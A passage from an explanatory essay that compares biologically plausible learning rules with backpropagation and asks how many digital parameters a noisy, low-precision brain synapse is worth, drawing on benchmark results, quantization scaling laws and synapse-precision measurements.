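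This calculation is close to a worst case because its inputs vary equally in every direction. Werfel and colleagues note that perturbation rules do better when the problem has fewer effective dimensions, as many real tasks probably do. Node perturbation can also keep up with gradient descent when there are few output units. Werfel and colleagues warn in their 2005 journal version that all of these comparisons depend on the inputs and the task. *Node Perturbation Can Effectively Train Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) proposes speeding up node perturbation by removing the correlations between units' activities, but this also helps backpropagation, so it doesn't necessarily close the gap.

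*Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST* (Inoue, 2026) reports experiments on a standard set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. The network had about 80,000 weights and one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) of 100 units. Weight perturbation eventually classified about 97% of new digits correctly, compared with 97.5 to 98% for backpropagation, but it took 450,000 updates on batches of 4,000 images, or 1.8 billion image presentations. After ten passes through the data, or 600,000 presentations, backpropagation had reached 97.4% and weight perturbation 90.2%. In a network with five hidden layers, weight perturbation reached only 73.1% in ten passes, and one of the longer runs improved for a while and then collapsed.

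Weight perturbation can therefore find good weights, at least on an easy task, but it needs a lot of experience, and animals have a limited amount. A brain might still use trial and error for a modest number of neurons close to its outputs, or to fine-tune a skill, but it would need a more efficient rule for the rest.

### Random feedback

Feedback alignment, which Lillicrap and colleagues introduced, keeps backpropagation's backward pass but sends the error through fixed random connections instead of copies of the forward weights. It's not obvious why this should work, but the two-weight network from the first section helps explain it. Its input is 2, its weights are 0.5 and 3, and the right answer is 5. To correct the first weight, backpropagation multiplies the output's error by the second weight, 3. Suppose feedback alignment multiplies the error by −1 instead, which has the wrong sign.

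The first weight now moves the wrong way and turns negative, and the error climbs from 2 to about 60. The correction to the second weight depends on the middle unit's activity, which has turned negative along with the first weight, so the second weight starts to fall too. Once it is below zero, it has the same sign as the feedback connection, and the corrections move the first weight in the right direction. With small enough steps, the weights settle at about −2.83 and −0.88, where the error is zero. The forward weights have adapted to the feedback connection, so it never needed a copy of them.

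In a large network this alignment is only partial, and the misalignment grows as the error travels back through the layers. If each layer preserved the direction of the error signal with a cosine of 0.9, and the layers' deviations were independent, the cosine after ten layers would be about 0.35. By the rough formula in the previous section, a step in the resulting direction would gain only about 12% as much as a step along the true gradient.

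Direct feedback alignment sends the output's error straight to every layer, each through its own fixed random connections, instead of passing it back one layer at a time. Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, point out a weakness that no choice of fixed connections can fix. In backpropagation, the error signal a unit receives depends on how later units respond to the current input, since a unit that is switched off passes nothing back. Fixed connections are the same for every input, so they miss this dependence, and they miss more of it in deeper networks.

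In their results on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, direct feedback alignment fell further behind backpropagation in a deeper network. A network with four layers got 71.6% right with direct feedback alignment and 81.4% with backpropagation. In ResNet-32, which has 32 layers, the figures were 60.6% and 92.2% when each of 16 modules received its own feedback. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, they were 15.2% and 68.0%. Lin and colleagues improved the method by giving each module a small extra network that learns to predict the final answer and supplies feedback that varies with the input. This raised ResNet-32's accuracy to 81.5% on CIFAR-10 and 50.5% on CIFAR-100, still well below backpropagation.

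Direct feedback alignment has had more success elsewhere. Launay, Poli and colleagues (2020) found in *Direct Feedback Alignment Scales to Modern Deep Learning Tasks and Architectures* that it came close to backpropagation on several tasks, including recommender systems and rendering 3D scenes, but that the gap was larger in Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They attributed this to training practices that suit backpropagation. Filipovich, Cappelli and colleagues (2022), including Launay, then measured scaling laws for Transformers in *Scaling Laws Beyond Backpropagation* and found no size at which the rule's reduction in computation made up for its higher error.

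### Feedback that learns to match

Random feedback causes errors because the backward connections don't match the forward ones, so an obvious improvement is to let the backward connections learn. *Reconstructing Backpropagation from Forward Fluctuations in Noise-modulated Neural Networks* (Ikemoto, 2026) describes how a "weight mirror" does this with noise.

Suppose the units in one layer fluctuate randomly and independently. If unit A connects to unit B with a weight of 3, B's input rises by 3 on average when A's output rises by 1. The covariance between A's output and B's input, divided by the variance of A's output, therefore equals the weight. A feedback synapse from B to A touches both neurons, so it could accumulate this covariance with a Hebbian rule and reach the right strength without access to the forward synapse's weight.

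Weight perturbation and weight mirrors both use noise, but weight mirrors need far fewer samples. In weight perturbation, every other weight in the network interferes with the measurement of a given weight. A synapse in a weight mirror compares one neuron's fluctuation with the input to the next neuron, so only that neuron's other inputs interfere. With 1,000 inputs of similar strength, the interference in one sample is about 32 times as large as the effect of a single weight, so it takes on the order of 1,000 samples for the weight to stand out. The number of samples doesn't depend on how many neurons the network has, because all the feedback synapses can measure at once.

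Another method, named after Kolen and Pollack, brings the forward and backward synapses between two neurons to the same strength without measuring anything. Both synapses make identical changes, and both also decay slightly towards zero. The identical changes don't affect the difference between their strengths, so the decay steadily shrinks it. With a decay of 1% per step, less than 1% of the original difference remains after 500 steps.

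Real neurons communicate in spikes, which makes covariance harder to measure. Guerguiev, Kording and Richards (2019), in *Spike-based causal inference for weight alignment*, found a rule by which spiking neurons can learn the right backward connections, and it beat feedback alignment on CIFAR-10 and several other image datasets. A newer version, Spike-based Alignment Learning, appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2026. According to the University of Bern's *Novel learning mechanism for brain-inspired networks* (2026), it uses random variation in the timing of spikes. If the connection from neuron A to neuron B is stronger than the one from B to A, A makes B fire more often than B makes A fire. Each synapse can detect this imbalance from the spikes of the two neurons it connects and correct it. Timo Gierlich, Mihai Petrovici and their colleagues tested the rule in networks ranging from brain-like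 models to image recognition. It did much better than models that cannot correct the imbalance, though backpropagation was still the most accurate.

### Rules without a separate error signal

Some rules need no backward pass. In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of the next, and error units hold the difference between the predicted and actual activity. During learning, the output is held at the correct answer, and the activity of the layers between input and output shifts until the total prediction error is as small as possible. The weights change only after this, each in proportion to the sending unit's activity times the receiving unit's prediction error.

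In the two-weight example, the first weight predicts a middle activity of 1, and the second predicts an output of three times the middle activity. With the output held at 5, the middle unit settles at 1.6, a compromise that leaves prediction errors of 0.6 in the middle and 0.2 at the output. The first weight's correction is then 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 and the second's is 1.6 × 0.2 = 0.32. Backpropagation's corrections were 12 and 2, so predictive coding changes both weights in the same directions as backpropagation but in different proportions. If the output influences the middle unit only weakly, the proportions approach backpropagation's.

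Equilibrium propagation works in a similar way, for networks that settle into a stable state. The network settles once by itself and once with its output nudged slightly towards the right answer. Each connection then changes by

Δ*w* ∝ (*a* × *b* with the nudge − *a* × *b* without it) / β

where *a* and *b* are the activities of the two units it connects and β is the strength of the nudge. As the nudge gets smaller, the change approaches the true gradient. The connections have to be equally strong in both directions, so weight transport comes back as a condition on the wiring. The network also has to settle twice for every example, which is slow on an ordinary computer.

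Forward-Forward, which Hinton proposed in 2022, departs furthest from backpropagation. Each layer has its own goal and receives no error from later layers. The network processes real examples and false ones, such as an image with the wrong label, and each layer adjusts its weights to increase its "goodness" on real examples and decrease it on false ones. Goodness is the sum of the layer's squared activities, so activities of 1 and 2 give a goodness of 5. This process is easy to imagine in a brain, but no layer gets information about what would be useful to later layers.

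A model built from more realistic parts also needed feedback from higher layers. In *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning*, Galloni, Peddada and colleagues (2025) trained small networks with separate excitatory and inhibitory cells and separate dendrites to classify handwritten digits. When the hidden layers learned by a Hebbian rule alone, their units became highly selective, but many of them learned much the same thing, roughly the average image of a digit, and the networks classified digits poorly. The networks performed well once signals from higher layers reached the dendrites and inhibitory cells learned to cancel the part of those signals that carried no information about the error.

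### The results on ImageNet

The usual test of whether a rule scales is ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. In their survey of learning rules, *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, Al Mubasher and Awad (2026) collected the best published result for each family of rules.

| Rule | How the error reaches earlier layers | Largest test | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
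| Weight mirror | Feedback connections learned from noise | ImageNet: 69.8% right (ResNet-18), 76.6% (ResNet-50) | 69.9%, 77.1% |
| Kolen–Pollack | Matching changes in both directions | ImageNet: 76.1% (ResNet-50) | 77.1% |
| Product feedback alignment | Two sets of feedback connections in a row | ImageNet: 69.3% (ResNet-18) | 69.7% |
| Feedback alignment | Fixed random connections | ImageNet: about a quarter of backpropagation's accuracy | |
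| Equilibrium propagation | Settling with and without a nudge | CIFAR-10: 88.3% | About 0.6 points better |
| Predictive coding | Settling of prediction errors | A reduced ImageNet, with about 15 layers | Slightly better |
| Dendritic localized learning | Teaching signals within each neuron's dendrites | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and small parts of ImageNet | Comparable |
| Forward-Forward | None | ImageNet: 26.2% | 76.2%, from a separate study |

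With ResNet-18, the weight mirror had an error of 30.2%, almost the same as backpropagation's 30.1%, so exact copies of the forward weights are unnecessary even on a hard task. The Forward-Forward comparison is less fair because the 76.2% accuracy comes from a different study that used a standard ResNet-50, but the 50-point gap is too large for that to explain.

Al Mubasher and Awad sort brain-like learning rules by whether an error signal travels back through the network. Weight mirrors, the Kolen–Pollack method and every kind of feedback alignment send one back, and the best of these rival backpropagation. The rules they call strictly local, including Hebbian learning, spike-timing rules and rules that use only signals within a dendrite, send back no error signal in any form. No strictly local rule has matched backpropagation on full ImageNet. The researchers say they would change their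 minds if one equaled backpropagation on full ImageNet, or in a GPT-style language model, with a comparable amount of computation. When they last searched, in June 2026, nobody had published such a rule.

This is a rather strict test for the brain. A synapse can use a weight mirror or the Kolen–Pollack rule with only the signals that reach it, so these rules are local in the sense that matters for a neuron, even though the survey puts them in the other group. They do require a pathway that carries errors back, and the dendritic signals in mice are some evidence that brains have one. If brains do, the rules at the top of the table are the better guide to how brains scale, but if brains have only Hebbian change and broadcast chemicals, the rules at the bottom are a better guide.

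Several rules fall between these groups. E-prop, which the survey treats as the strongest rule for learning over time, keeps a fading trace at each synapse, like the traces in the hippocampus, and combines it with a learning signal specific to each neuron. It has trained recurrent spiking networks to recognise speech sounds and play two Atari games, though somewhat worse than backpropagation in each case. Sign symmetry requires feedback connections to share only the sign of the forward weights (Etter, 2025, *The brain as a blueprint*). It comes within a few points of backpropagation on ImageNet, which fits the previous section's rough estimate that signs without sizes keep most of the gain per step.

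The published tests used networks much smaller than modern language models, let alone the brain. ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, and Kimi K3 has around 100,000 times as many. A difference of half a point at 25 million weights might grow or vanish at a trillion.

### Networks that build their own learning circuit

Even the successful rules assume that the feedback pathway is already wired before learning starts, with each error unit next to the right forward unit. In *How Biological Synapses Self-Assemble Gradient Learning*, published in PNAS in October 2026, Liao, Ziyin and colleagues (2024) asked whether that arrangement could arise by itself. Liao told MIT's news office that "the brain has to organize itself" (Michalowski, 2026, *How artificial neural networks build their own learning machinery*).

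Liao and colleagues' network has two streams. An upward stream processes the input, and a downward stream carries the error back from the output. The connections between the streams start out random and change by local rules. They only deliver signals that control how the other stream's synapses change, without making its neurons fire. The two streams don't need the same number of neurons, so no neuron has a preassigned partner. Liao and colleagues proved that, up to an approximation error, the stacked network performs a general form of gradient descent in which the step sizes also emerge from learning.

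*The Self-Assembling Brain* (Huh, 2026), a commentary on the paper, reports that the network came close to backpropagation on image benchmarks and beat it under some conditions. It did best with about five to eight times as many feedback connections as forward ones, which resembles the dense feedback in the sensory cortex. But deeper versions could lose their alignment and diverge, because small mismatches between the streams compound from layer to layer and nothing in the rules directly limits them. The network also keeps backpropagation's separate forward and backward phases. The tests used fairly easy benchmarks such as CIFAR-10, so the results are better evidence that a brain could grow the circuit for a learning rule than that the circuit would work at the brain's size.

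### Is the gap due to the hardware?

Defenders of brain-like rules can reply that the comparison is run on hardware that favors backpropagation. The computer scientist Sara Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" for the way an idea's success depends on the machines available to test it. Graphics chips multiply large tables of numbers very quickly, and backpropagation consists mostly of such multiplications. Brain-like rules often involve sparse events, memory at each unit and constant small updates, which these chips handle inefficiently. The rules therefore run more slowly, and researchers have probably tuned them less because each experiment takes longer.

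This objection is strong against rules that need a network to settle into a stable state. According to the survey, one form of predictive coding that matches backpropagation needs about 100 times as much computation. A physical circuit can settle by itself, so most of that computation might be unnecessary on different hardware or in brain tissue.

Different hardware hardly helps the perturbation rules, because the extra factors in Werfel and colleagues' formulas apply to the number of training examples, which is the same whatever the learner runs on. Random feedback also ends up with lower accuracy than a weight mirror on the same kind of hardware, so the chips can't explain that gap. Filipovich and colleagues found no advantage in direct feedback alignment even after allowing for the possible savings in computation.

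Engineers have also built neuromorphic chips, which keep memory and processing together and communicate by spikes, as neurons do. Intel's Loihi beat conventional solvers by a factor of more than 1,000 on one kind of problem, measured by energy used multiplied by time taken. Some of these chips can adjust their connections as they run, but only with local rules. Engineers still train large spiking networks with a form of backpropagation on graphics chips, then transfer the trained networks to neuromorphic chips. Suitable hardware has been available for some years, at least at small scale, but it hasn't yet led to a competitive learning rule. That weakens the hardware explanation, although far fewer people have worked on these chips than on graphics chips.

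### Does the rule change what a network learns?

Another way to investigate which learning rule the brain uses is to compare what networks learn under each rule with activity in human brains. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, Leutenegger (2026) trained four copies of a small image network on CIFAR-10, using backpropagation, feedback alignment, predictive coding and a spike-timing rule, and left a fifth copy untrained. Backpropagation still trained the final layers of the predictive-coding and spike-timing copies. The network trained with backpropagation classified 75.0% of new images correctly, compared with 57.4% for spike timing, 56.7% for predictive coding and 38.8% for feedback alignment.

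The brain data were fMRI scans, which track blood flow as an indirect measure of neural activity, from three people who looked at 720 photographs. For every pair of photographs, Leutenegger calculated how much the responses differed in a brain area and in a layer of the network, then correlated the two sets of differences. The correlation would be close to 1 if the same pairs of photographs produced similar responses in both.

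All the scores were very low. In V1, the first visual area of the cortex, the untrained network scored 0.053, backpropagation 0.022 and feedback alignment 0.009. At face value, architecture matters more than training in early vision, but a re-analysis in November 2026 found that this result depends on how the data are processed. When the analysis put the network's units on a common scale, backpropagation scored slightly higher than the untrained network. A single number for each photograph, its brightness, also scored as well in V1 as the untrained network.

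In an area that responds to objects, backpropagation scored 0.008 and the untrained network scored −0.003, and this advantage remained in the re-analysis. The trained networks didn't differ reliably from one another in that area, despite large differences in accuracy. In the inferior temporal cortex, a later stage of object recognition, no two of the five networks differed reliably.

The study had only three people, a small network and weak correlations, so it can't show whether the brain's learning rule leads to different knowledge than backpropagation does. But it suggests that resemblance to brain scans is a poor way to identify the rule, since two networks can differ by 36 points in accuracy and resemble the scans about equally.

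### What the learning rule does to the ratio

If the brain's learning rule is weaker than backpropagation, a brain needs more connections than an artificial network to reach the same error, so a synapse is equivalent to less than one parameter. Scaling laws give a rough estimate of the difference. If the weaker rule multiplies the error by *c* at every size, and the error approaches zero as networks grow, the brain needs *c*^(1/α) times as many connections to match backpropagation, where α is the scaling exponent.

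With ResNet-50, the weight mirror's error was 23.4% and backpropagation's was 22.9%, so *c* is about 1.02. If α is 0.1, a brain with feedback of that quality would need about 1.24 times as many connections. For direct feedback alignment in Lin and colleagues' four-layer network, *c* is about 1.5, and the brain would need 68 times as many connections at the same α. If α is 0.3, it would need 4 times as many, so the estimate depends as much on α as on the learning rule.

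Extra connections may help a weak rule less than a strong one if they add depth, but the formula also assumes they help both equally. Direct feedback alignment did worse with 32 layers than with four, while backpropagation did better. Depth may hurt the brain less than it hurts a deep artificial network, because the cortex's main path for recognising objects runs through only about four areas, though each contains several layers of cells.

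Feedback synapses add to the number of synapses a brain would need to match one parameter. With one feedback synapse for each forward one and the weight mirror's small penalty, it would need about 2.5. With eight feedback synapses for each forward one, the top of the range in which Liao and colleagues' network did best, it would need about 11. Both figures are probably too high, because feedback in the cortex does more than carry errors.

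If the brain's learning rule is stronger than backpropagation, a synapse would instead be worth more than a parameter, and a network with as many parameters as a brain has synapses might fall short of the brain's abilities. None of the brain-like rules tested so far clearly beats backpropagation, but most of their designers were trying to approximate it, so these tests were unlikely to find a better one. Hinton thinks backpropagation is the stronger rule. If he is right, but the brain still routes errors about as well as a weight mirror, the learning rule alone makes a parameter worth between one and ten synapses.

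## Does a noisy, low-precision synapse count for less than a digital weight?

The tests of brain-like learning rules ran on digital weights, which have the same value every time a computer reads or copies them. A synapse's strength depends on membrane and protein that are always changing, and many spikes that reach the synapse have no effect on the next neuron. If it takes several synapses to match one precise weight, a brain's synapse count overstates the number of parameters a network needs.

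### Where the noise comes from

A spike that arrives at a synapse releases transmitter only some of the time. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, worked with release probabilities from 0.1 to 0.5. At 0.2, four spikes out of five do nothing. After *n* spikes with release probability *p*, the average number of releases is *np*, and the noise relative to that average is

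√((1 − *p*) / (*np*))

With *p* at 0.2, this is 200% for a single spike and 20% for a hundred spikes.

Even when a release succeeds, the response varies. Only a few of the receptors on the receiving side may open, and the effect depends on where the transmitter lands relative to them. A quick burst of spikes can also temporarily raise or lower the release probability.

A synapse's strength also drifts, because the cell keeps replacing the receptors and other proteins that determine it. Many synapses sit on spines, small bulges on the dendrite. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* reports that small spines can disappear within days, while large ones can last for months or years.

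A failed release adds noise to one reading of a synapse's strength, and this noise averages out over many spikes or many synapses. Drift changes the stored strength, so averaging over spikes gives an accurate estimate of the changed strength but doesn't recover the original.

### How many bits a synapse holds

Measuring how precisely the brain sets a synapse's strength requires two synapses that should have ended up equally strong. Bartol and colleagues noticed that such pairs occur naturally where one axon makes two contacts with the same dendrite. Both contacts receive the same spikes and belong to the same receiving neuron, so a learning rule that depends on the activity of the two neurons should give them the same strength. Any difference between them measures the brain's imprecision.

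The team used electron microscopy to reconstruct a block of rat hippocampus measuring 6 by 6 by 5 micrometres. They measured the volume of each spine's rounded head, which closely tracks the strength of its synapse. Including some from two other rats, they found 17 pairs of synapses in which the same axon contacted the same dendrite twice. The two heads in a pair were nearly identical in size, and their standard deviation was typically 8.3% of their mean. Two synapses from the same axon on different dendrites were no more alike than two synapses picked at random.

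The largest spine heads had about 60 times the volume of the smallest. For an ideal observer to tell neighbouring sizes apart 69% of the time, a common threshold in perception experiments, each size must be about 17% larger than the one before. A 60-fold range contains about 26 such steps, because ln 60 / ln 1.17 ≈ 26, and a synapse with 26 distinguishable sizes can store log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits.

In *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same block by sorting 288 spine heads into non-overlapping bins, and found 24 sizes. Each synapse would hold 4.59 bits if all 24 sizes were equally common, but they are not, which lowers the figure to 4.1. The new method is also less sensitive to outliers. Adding one unusually large spine from another data set raises the count to 25 under the new method and to 39 under the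 old one.

The number of bits is more certain than the number of sizes, because it grows only with the logarithm of the number of sizes. Even 39 sizes would store only 5.3 bits. Samavat and colleagues give their 24 sizes a standard error of 5.4, which corresponds to a range of roughly 4.2 to 4.9 bits. The sample is the weakest point, because their estimate of precision came from only 10 pairs in one small piece of one brain region.

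A neuron can't read all the bits a synapse stores from a single spike, because the synapse either releases transmitter or fails to, which conveys at most one bit. Bartol and colleagues calculated that at a release probability of 0.2, it takes 581 spikes for the average release to settle to within 8.3%, which is nearly ten minutes at one spike per second or 23 seconds at 25 per second. They concluded that the chemistry that sets a synapse's size must average the synapse's activity over minutes.

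A synapse may also store information in its location. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* counts the places where a new synapse could form as well as the strengths it could have. If a synapse could connect to any of 1,000 neurons, the choice of neuron would hold about 10 bits, roughly twice the 4 to 5 bits held by its size. A weight in a fully connected network has a fixed place, so its location adds no information. This is the best argument for counting a synapse as more than 4 to 5 bits, but it depends on how many neurons a growing synapse can reach and how often learning moves it, and neither number is well known.

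### Networks that run on a few bits per weight

Quantization reduces a weight's precision by rounding it to one of a small set of values, such as 16 values for four bits or two for one bit. In *Scaling Laws for Precision*, Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) fitted scaling laws to more than 465 training runs and found that lowering the precision of a network's weights has a similar effect to using a smaller network, so each weight counts as a fraction of a full-precision parameter. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) also describes how extra parameters can make up for lost precision when weights are in floating-point form.

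Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues (2026), in *1-Bit Wonder*, fitted a formula for the trade:

effective parameters = *N* × (1 − e^(−*P*/3.32))

where *N* is the number of weights and *P* the average number of bits per weight. The first few bits add most of the value. Panferov, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *QuEST*, measured a harsher case, in which they rounded the signals passing between units as well as the weights.

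| Nominal bits | Value of one weight, rounding weights only (Maskey and colleagues) | Value of one weight, rounding weights and signals (Panferov and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 1.02 |

The values in the middle column come from the formula and include an extra quarter of a bit per weight to store a scale shared by each block of 64 weights. The two methods give nearly the same result at four bits but very different results at one. Most of that difference probably comes from lowering the precision of the signals, since Panferov and colleagues found that one-bit weights did surprisingly well when they left the signals precise.

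Under the formula, a weight stored at 4.1 to 4.7 bits is equivalent to 0.71 to 0.76 of a full-precision weight. If a synapse differed from a weight only in the precision of its stored strength, the 164 trillion synapses in the neocortex would be equivalent to about 120 trillion parameters. This correction is small compared with the tenfold disagreement over the number of synapses.

Maskey and colleagues also compared three language models whose weights each took up about 7.8 gigabytes. One had 4 billion 16-bit weights, one had 12 billion 4-bit weights, and one had 31 billion 1-bit weights. They scored 33%, 51% and 52% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and 28%, 49% and 45% on school mathematics problems. The formula gives the three models about 4.0, 8.7 and 9.7 billion effective parameters, which fits the large gain from 16 bits to 4 and the small gain on MMLU from 4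 bits to 1.

Kumar and colleagues found that the most efficient precision was roughly 6 to 8 bits, and better rounding methods have since lowered it. Large commercial models are also moving to lower precision. Maskey and colleagues describe a recent trend towards 4-bit formats and give Moonshot's Kimi K2, which came before Kimi K3, as an example of a model with low-precision weights. Their scaling law is based on models of up to 3.9 billion weights, and that of Panferov and colleagues on models of up to 800 million, so the exact values may differ for larger models.

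These networks run on a few bits per weight, but training them took higher precision. Both teams rounded the weights for the forward pass, kept a precise copy of each weight, and computed the gradients in high precision. The copy is important because learning proceeds in tiny steps. If a weight has 16 evenly spaced values from −1 to 1, neighbouring values are 0.133 apart, so rounding would erase a correction of 0.001. A precise copy can add up these corrections until, after about 67 of them, the rounded weight moves to the next value.

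A synapse that learned by small corrections would need something equivalent. It might have a chemical version of the precise copy, since the enzyme CaMKII adds up calcium signals in the spine over minutes to hours. It could also jump a whole step at random, with probability proportional to the correction. In the example, a correction of 0.001 would cause a jump 0.75% of the time, which is right on average but adds noise. The 0.71 to 0.76 estimate therefore assumes that the brain has some way to learn from corrections smaller than one step, which engineers handle with extra memory.

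### The theoretical price of coarse weights

We can calculate exactly how much capacity a simple classifier loses when its weights are coarse. The classifier multiplies each of its *N* inputs by a weight, adds the results, and answers "yes" if the total is positive and "no" otherwise. It must memorise random patterns that each have a random yes-or-no label. Its capacity is the largest number of patterns per weight for which some setting of the weights gets every label right.

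With continuous weights, the capacity is 2. Thomas Cover showed this by counting in 1965. For *P* patterns there are 2^*P* possible labellings, and the classifier can produce

2 × [C(*P*−1, 0) + C(*P*−1, 1) + … + C(*P*−1, *N*−1)]

of them, where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With two weights and four patterns, that is 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of the 16 labellings, or exactly half. The classifier can always produce half the labellings when there are twice as many patterns as weights. As *N* grows, the change around that point becomes abrupt, so that the classifier can learn almost any labelling below it and almost none above. Elizabeth Gardner reached the same capacity in 1988 with a method from statistical physics that also works for other kinds of weights.

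Suppose instead that each weight can only be +1 or −1. There are then 2^*N* possible settings, and each new pattern rules out about half of those that remain. After *N* patterns, about one setting is left on average, so the capacity can't exceed 1. The true figure is lower because a few sets of patterns leave many settings, which raises the average, while most sets leave none. Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard calculated in 1989 that the capacity is about 0.83.

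A continuous weight is therefore worth about 2.4 two-valued weights on this task. The language models gave a similar figure, with a value of 0.31 meaning that about 3.2 one-bit weights match one precise weight. This ratio doesn't grow with the network. The coarse weights also use their storage better. Each one-bit weight stores 0.83 bits' worth of labels, while a 16-bit weight stores at most 2, so using more weights with fewer bits can work better when memory is fixed.

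Both capacities only concern whether a good setting of the weights exists. Finding one is hard with two-valued weights because they can't change gradually, even if the learner can go back over the patterns as often as it likes. A brain meets many experiences only once, and when synaptic strengths are bounded and coarse, new memories overwrite old ones. But in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, Barrett and van Rossum (2008) found that below a critical number of synapses per neuron, coarse synapses with a well-chosen learning rule stored about as much as continuous, unbounded ones. That critical number is similar to the numbers found in brains.

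### When extra synapses make learning worse

A fixed rounding error does less harm than drift, which keeps adding new errors. In a large enough circuit, drift can cancel the benefit of more synapses. Raman and O'Leary's *Fundamental bounds on learning performance in neural circuits* (2018) works out the circuit size at which this happens. PNAS published the final version in 2019, with Adriana Perez Rotondo as a third author.

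The study began with simulations in which one network set the task and networks of several sizes learned to copy it. All of them were large enough to copy it perfectly. When the only noise was in the learning rule, larger networks learned faster and ended up with less error. When every synapse also had a little noise of its own, performance improved with size up to a point and then got worse.

A simplified version of their argument explains why. Suppose *N* synapses share a task, and error feedback arrives once every interval *T*. During each interval, the synapses change in three ways.

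- **Useful change** follows the gradient downhill and has total size γ₁*T* across the whole circuit. If every synapse has a slope of *g*, this change lowers the error by γ₁*T* × *g*√*N*, so the same amount of change achieves more in a larger circuit.
- **Misdirected change** has total size γ₂*T* and points in a direction unrelated to the gradient. It comes from flaws in the learning rule, outdated feedback and the learning of other tasks.
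- **Drift** is independent at each synapse, with variance γ₃²*T*. The variances add up, so the squared size of the drift across the circuit is γ₃²*TN*.

Random changes are as likely to go uphill as downhill, but near a good solution the error curves upwards in most directions, so they raise it on average. The increase is proportional to the squared size of the change. The harm done by misdirected change and drift, divided by the benefit of useful change, is then proportional to

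γ₂²*T*² / √*N* + γ₃²*T*√*N*

The first term falls as the circuit grows and the second rises. The total is smallest when they are equal, at

*N*\* = *T* × (γ₂ / γ₃)²

Raman and O'Leary's own approximate formula for a linear network looks more complicated but reduces to the same expression. At the best size, drift causes as much total unwanted change as the learning rule's mistakes do. If γ₂ is 1, γ₃ is 0.01 and *T* is 1, the best size is 10,000 synapses, and halving the drift raises it to 40,000. The ratio of harm to benefit rises only gradually beyond the best size, reaching about 1.7 times its minimum in a circuit ten times too large.

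The formula implies that a circuit with a worse learning rule should be larger. A brain with an imprecise rule could gain from synapses that add nothing to what the circuit can represent, because they make the right answer easier to reach. A network trained by backpropagation on precise weights would have less use for them, so counting such synapses as parameters overstates the size that network needs. Drift also limits how far extra synapses can make up for a weak rule. They help only up to *N*\*, whereas in the previous section's estimate, based on scaling laws, more connections always helped.

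Nobody has measured γ₂ and γ₃ for a real circuit, so we can't yet use the theory to tell whether any part of the brain is near its best size. *N*\* is also the number of synapses that learn one task from one error signal, and a brain can contain many such groups. Designers can remove any drift in a digital weight, so this limit doesn't apply to ordinary networks.

### Noise that protects memories

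Noise can also improve learning. A learner that changes only after mistakes stops as soon as it gets the answer right, even if only barely. For example, if a neuron should fire when its input exceeds 1 and learning stops when the input reaches 1.01, noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 during recall will keep the neuron silent about 42% of the time. If the same noise is present during learning, the neuron keeps making mistakes, so its synapses keep strengthening. Once the input reaches 1.1, the neuron stays silent only about 2% of the time.

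Zhang, Zhang and Stepanyants (2021), in *Noise in Neurons and Synapses Enables Reliable Associative Memory Storage*, studied this effect in model networks of excitatory and inhibitory neurons. Each network learned a sequence of activity patterns in which one pattern triggers the next, so an early mistake can disrupt the rest of the sequence. They added noise to the synapses and firing thresholds and made some neurons fire, or fail to fire, by mistake. Networks recalled their sequences reliably when the noise during learning was slightly stronger than the noise during recall.

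However, networks that learned under more noise could store fewer patterns. Even so, the networks could recall the most information in total when there was some noise during learning, even if recall itself was noise-free. Zhang and colleagues also found that networks filled to capacity resemble local circuits in the mammalian cortex in several ways, but that is only indirect evidence that real brains use noise for this purpose.

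The benefit of noise does not make a synapse worth more than a digital weight, because engineers get a similar benefit from dropout, which switches off random units during training. They can turn this noise off when the network is in use, whereas a synapse's releases keep failing.

### The energy argument for unreliable synapses

Reliable transmission takes more energy, which may explain why synapses evolved to be so unreliable. Suppose 100 of a neuron's inputs are active at once, each with a release probability of 0.25. On average 25 of them release transmitter, with a standard deviation of 4.3, or about 17%. Making every release certain would remove this variation but use four times as much transmitter. The same amount of transmitter could instead supply 400 unreliable inputs. The total would then vary by about 9%, and the neuron would receive signals from four times as many sources, which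 may be more useful than receiving the first 100 perfectly.

Bartol and colleagues suggest in passing that unreliable release could save energy, because a long-term memory needs a stable physical structure but no single spike has to read it accurately. Computers face a similar tradeoff between precision and energy. Maskey and colleagues note that moving data accounts for much of a chip's energy use, so the memory a model takes up is a rough guide to how much energy it uses. In their comparison at equal memory, the 31 billion low-precision weights outperformed the 4 billion high-precision ones on every test.

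If energy was what limited the brain, evolution would have favoured many low-energy synapses over fewer precise ones, and the brain would have more synapses than the number of precise weights needed for the same job. This weakens the case for treating a brain's synapse count as a lower bound on a network's parameter count.

How much to discount a synapse relative to a digital weight depends on how much of the brain's averaging uses duplicate synapses. One weight connects two units, but two neurons can connect through several synapses. Bartol and colleagues cite 4 to 8 contacts between some pairs of large pyramidal cells in the cortex. If those contacts only averaged out one another's noise, together they would be equivalent to one weight, and each would be worth only 0.09 to 0.18 parameters after the loss of about a quarter for limited precision. A synapse could be worth closer to 0.7 parameters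 if it is the only contact between two neurons and the noise averages out across hundreds of different inputs. The lower estimate assumes that duplicate contacts do the same job, which may be wrong if they sit on different branches of the dendrite and each branch processes its inputs separately.

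## Does spike timing make one neuron worth many artificial units?

An artificial unit adds up all its inputs at once. A neuron's response can depend on when each spike arrives and on which branch of its dendrites. If an artificial network needs many weights to reproduce that response, a brain's synapse count understates how many parameters it would take to replace the brain.

### A neuron that leaks

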